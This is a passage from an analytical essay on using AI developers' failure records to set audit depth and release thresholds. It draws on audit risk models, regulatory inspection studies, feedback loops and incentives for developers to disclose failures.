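p < K / (K + L)

If L is 19 times K, the threshold for all three developers is 1/20, or 5%. On the pooled rates, A (6.7%), C (8.7%) and B (16.7%) all start above it, so none of them should release a model without an audit. One standard pass lowers A to 2.3% and C to 3.1%, which are both below the threshold. B is still at 6.3% after one pass and needs a second independent pass, which lowers it to 2.2%.

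More testing can be worthwhile even below the threshold. Suppose each developer has passed once and can have a second, independent standard audit, after which it releases on a pass and withholds on a flag. Without the second audit, the cheaper choice for B is to withhold, at an average cost of 0.94K. With it, failing releases that pass again cost 0.36K on average and sound ones that the audit flags cost 0.09K, for a total of 0.45K. The second audit therefore saves 0.49K at B, compared with 0.31K at C and 0.21K at A by the same calculation. The larger saving is a reason to audit B more deeply, regardless of any wish to punish it. If the audit costs 0.4K, only B should have it, and if it costs 0.1K, all three should.

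### When failure could be catastrophic

The threshold falls quickly as the possible damage grows.

| L, as a multiple of K | Threshold | Independent standard passes A needs | C needs | B needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 19 | 5% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 99 | 1% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The figures in the lower rows are hard to achieve in practice. If auditors share blind spots, as assumed earlier, no number of audits by similar teams would get B to 1%. A single audit could do so only if its detection rate were above 95%.

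People who disagree about L can still agree about a release. After one standard pass, the odds are 42 to 1 that A's release is sound, so releasing has the lower expected loss as long as L is below 42K. The break-even value of L is 31.5K for C and 15K for B. Analysts who put L at 20K and 30K would both release A's and C's models and withhold B's.

Catastrophes make agreement much harder because the rule uses the average cost of a failing release, and a very rare disaster can dominate that average. Suppose most failing releases cost 10K but a few cost 10,000K. If one failing release in 1,000 ends in disaster, the average is about 20K and the threshold is 4.8%. If one in 100 does, the average is about 110K and the threshold is 0.9%. A's release, at 2.3%, lies between these thresholds, and no developer's record is long enough to show which disaster rate is right.

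Developers also have a reason to prefer a higher threshold than the public would, since they bear most of the loss from a delay but only part of the loss from a failure. This is a good argument for having someone else set the threshold. For example, if L is 19K and the developer expects to bear half of it, its own threshold is 9.5%, and B would release after one pass.

When people disagree about L, reducing it may be easier than estimating it. If a developer first releases a model to a few closely watched customers, and this cuts the possible loss from 99K to 19K without changing K, the threshold for the limited release is 5% instead of 1%.

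### The audit risk model

Financial auditors have a formula for deciding how deep an audit should be:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error gets into the accounts. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditors miss it too. Auditors estimate the first two, choose an acceptable audit risk, and calculate how much detection risk that allows.

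An AI developer's prior failure rate is its inherent risk times its control risk. If half of B's models come out of training with a serious defect and B's own tests miss a third of those, B's prior failure rate is 16.7%. With a target of 5%, the detection risk at B can be at most 5 / 16.7, or 30%, so the auditors need a detection rate of at least 70%. At A, the detection risk can be as high as 75%, so a detection rate of 25% is enough.

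The formula has a well-known flaw. It gives the probability that a release is failing and also passes the audit, not the probability that a release is failing given that it passed. At B, a 70% detection rate meets the 5% target, but 6.3% of the releases that pass are failing.

| | Detection rate from the formula | Probability of failure after a pass | Detection rate needed for 5% after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
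| A | 25% | 5.6% | 34% |
| C | 42.5% | 5.7% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 6.3% | 76% |

The table assumes the usual false-alarm rate of 10%. The error grows with the prior failure rate. For a developer with a prior failure rate of 50%, the formula gives a required detection rate of 90%. At that detection rate, 10% of the releases that pass are failing releases, which is twice the target.

Even the corrected figures depend heavily on the record. An audit that catches 25% of failing releases barely tests A, since a pass lowers its probability of failure only from 6.7% to 5.6%. If A's true rate is 14%, the upper end of its interval, 12% of the releases that pass the audit would still be failing releases. Auditors who rarely look hard at A would also be slow to discover that its record was wrong. It therefore seems sensible to set a minimum audit depth for every developer and increase it for those with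 bad records.

### Evidence from other industries

Regulators in other fields have long used records to decide whom to inspect. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington built a model to explain why American firms often obeyed pollution rules even when inspections were infrequent and fines were small. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, restated his model and tested it on 114 students.

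The regulator in the model divides firms into two groups. Firms in the lenient group face rare inspections and small fines, and move to the strict group if an inspector catches them breaking the rules. A firm in the strict group that passes an inspection has some chance of moving back. In the experiment, students faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 in the lenient group, and a 50% chance and a fine of 300 in the strict one. When obeying the rules cost 200 a round, a student who cheated in the strict group would pay less on average, 150 in fines, but would give up the chance to return to the lenient group. Obeying costs less in the long run if that chance is 90% after a clean inspection, but not if it is 10%.

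The students responded in the direction Harrington predicted, but much less sharply. In the strict group, they cheated in 37% of rounds when the chance of returning to the lenient group was 90% and in 49% when it was 10%, whereas the model predicts 0% and 100%. In the lenient group, where the model also predicts cheating, they cheated in 86% to 89% of rounds. A developer like A might similarly become careless if its good record earned it only token audits.

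*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that Harrington's results need not hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their compliance costs, which is surely the case in AI. *Regulatory Dealing* offers another explanation for the same puzzle, in which the agency tolerates some violations to get more compliance elsewhere.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a real system of this kind for air pollution. It labels plants with especially serious or repeated violations "high priority violators" and subjects them to more inspections and higher fines until they have fixed every outstanding problem. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated what the system achieves. An earlier version of the paper by Blundell and colleagues gives these quarterly figures for 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013:

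| Status of plant | Quarters with an inspection | Average fine per quarter | Quarters with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | 0.3% |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 3.2% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 9.3% |

Blundell and colleagues modeled how plants decide to invest in cleaner equipment, then simulated fines that did not rise for high priority violators. With the same total fines, pollution damage would be 164% higher. Keeping the damage constant would take 519% more in fines. The result supports treating repeat offenders more harshly, but it is only indirect evidence for deeper audits because it comes from a simulation in which the researchers varied the fines and not the inspection policy.

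Evidence on inspections themselves comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which oversees safety in about 8 million American workplaces. OSHA and its state partners can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). One OSHA programme targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, and chose some inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this random selection to measure the effect of inspections and found that each one led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

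Inspecting the workplaces with bad records helped, but it wasn't the best use of inspectors' time. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where machine-learning models predicted that a visit would prevent the most. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. In their summary, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), they point out that a workplace with a bad record may not be among the most dangerous today, and acknowledge that firms may find it hard to understand or contest a choice made by an opaque algorithm.

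Inspectors' own judgement can be valuable too. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to double the inspection rate at some plants, on condition that it assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's usual visits, which it concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Those plants might get ten visits a year, while half of all plants got less than one. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though its information about the plants was poor.

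Together, these studies support using a developer's failure record to decide where to audit most closely, but not relying on the record alone. A regulator choosing between releases from A and B should also consider whether B has changed its training method, what B's staff report, and whether an audit would lead B to fix anything.

### How unequal inspection distorts the record

Developers that get more audits have more failures on record, and those failures then seem to justify more audits. Suppose two developers both have a true failure rate of 10%, and a regulator gives the first 60 standard audits and the second 40. If audits catch 70% of failing releases and raise no false alarms, they find 4.2 failing releases at the first developer and 2.8 at the second, on average. If the regulator divides the next 100 audits in proportion to those findings, it splits them 60 to 40 again, even though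 both developers fail at the same rate.

A small real difference in failure rates can lead to a very uneven split of audits. If the true rates are 10% and 11% and the regulator starts with an even split, the second developer gets 72% of the audits after ten such rounds and 92% after 25.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved a similar result for software that assigns police patrols. Their model is an urn with balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day someone draws a ball, sends an officer to that neighbourhood and puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the second neighbourhood.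 In a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California, one neighbourhood warranted 57% of the patrols but eventually received all of them.

The Gujarat experiment shows the first half of this loop in practice. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants assigned extra inspections were more than twice as likely to be inspected and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution limits. The researchers chose these plants at random, so the plants were not dirtier than the others to begin with.

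The simplest remedy is to count failures per audit. In the first example, both developers then have 7 failures per 100 audits, and the false difference disappears. In the EPA figures, high priority violators have violations in 29 times as many quarters as plants in compliance, but only about six times as many per inspection. This comparison is rough because plants report some violations themselves.

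Ensign and colleagues correct the software's data in a similar way. If police go to one neighbourhood 90% of the time, the software discards 90% of the crimes they discover there, or gives each one less weight. In their simulations, patrols then settled close to the correct split. Adding crimes that residents reported, which don't depend on where the police go, reduced the error but didn't remove it. For AI developers, this suggests that failures found by outsiders, as in the Hugging Face attack, would help but not be enough on their own.

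Counting failures per audit works only if the audits are equally good at detecting them. If they aren't, analysts also have to divide by each audit's detection rate, just as they correct incident counts for the share detected. Counts per audit can also mislead if auditors choose releases they already suspect.

Random audits avoid that last problem, but the Gujarat results suggest they are an inefficient way to find failures. A regulator could select perhaps one audit in five at random, conduct those at full depth to estimate failure rates, and target the rest where it expects problems. Because AI developers make few releases, the estimates would still be imprecise and would need pooling.

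### Incentives to report failures

Setting scrutiny by failure record can also lead developers to report failures less honestly. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that inspectors who go by injury rates miss firms whose low rates come from inaccurate reporting. It also uses the phrase "sheep in wolves' clothing" for firms that have high injury rates but comply fully with the rules.

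The incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer finds a defect in one of its past releases, and extra audits and delays will cost it S if the failure goes on its record. If it stays silent, outsiders discover the failure with probability q, and it then pays S plus a penalty P for hiding it. Suppose also that a developer that reports its own failure is spared a share r of the extra scrutiny. It saves money by reporting only if

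(1 − r) × S < q × (S + P)

Without any credit or penalty, silence is always cheaper unless discovery is certain. The penalty has to exceed these amounts to make reporting pay:

| Chance that outsiders discover the failure | Penalty needed, no credit | Penalty needed, half the scrutiny waived |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 × S | 4 × S |
| 30% | 2.3 × S | 0.7 × S |
| 50% | 1 × S | None |

Better detection helps as much as a bigger penalty. Random audits therefore also encourage disclosure, because they raise q for developers with clean records.

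However, waiving scrutiny can understate a developer's risk. If a regulator counted each of B's three failing releases as half a failure because B had reported them, B's pooled rate would fall from 16.7% to 11.7%, and passing one standard audit would lower it to 4.2%. B could then release after a single audit, although the best estimate of its risk would still be 6.3%. It would be safer to reward disclosure with lower fines or audit fees and leave the estimate unchanged. The EPA doesn't exempt plants from violator status for reporting their own violations, which keeps its records accurate but gives plants less reason to come forward.

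Letting old findings expire would reduce the consequences of reporting and give developers something to work towards. In the laboratory game, a student who always obeyed the rules would need 20 rounds on average to leave the strict group when the chance of return was 10%, and about two when it was 90%. Students cheated less when they could leave sooner. Cason and Gangadharan note that if inspectors sometimes wrongly accuse compliant firms and no firm can leave the strictest group, every firm eventually ends up there. With the standard audit's 10% false-alarm rate, a developer with 20 sound releases has an 88% chance of at least one flag.

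Pooling already lets B recover gradually. After seven more sound releases in a row, its rate would be 13.5%, and a single standard pass would meet the 5% threshold. Letting findings expire would speed this up by discarding evidence. If findings expired after ten releases and B's next ten were all sound, its rate would be 6.7%, the same as A's is now, whereas the full record would give 12.5%.

How long a finding should count depends on what it concerns. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that audit conclusions about a model go out of date quickly, while those about governance last longer because company structures change slowly. By that reasoning, a defect in one of B's old models could expire within a few releases, but a finding that B's managers skip the final checks should count until auditors confirm that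 the managers have stopped. The EPA similarly requires plants to fix their violations before they leave high priority status.

### What current AI rules and proposals use

Proposals for AI audits mostly set audit depth by capability. Brundage and colleagues base their recommended assurance levels on how close a company is to the state of the art, without distinguishing good records from bad ones. They also propose extra reviews after major changes such as new releases or serious incidents. An incident can therefore bring auditors back sooner, but it doesn't necessarily make the next audit deeper. Gomez and colleagues come closer to the audit risk model by describing internal audits that follow the developer's risk profile instead of covering every department in rotation. However, their plan only divides attention within one company, not between companies.

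Laws also tend to sort developers by capability or size. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These thresholds determine who has safety duties in general but do not set the depth of an audit. All signatories of the White House accord, including Nvidia and OpenAI, made the same commitments despite their very different histories.

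Records matter more after something has gone wrong. The AI Act allows the EU's AI Office to evaluate a model itself, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. California is asking a court for an injunction that would require OpenAI to make changes because of its alleged failures, without altering its competitors' duties.

In the release rule, a more capable model raises L because it can do more damage, while a worse record raises p. A regulator that considered only capability might decide that L was 99K for both A and B and require auditors to catch 87% of failing releases at each. A pass would then lower the probability of a failing release to the 1% threshold at A, but only to 2.8% at B.
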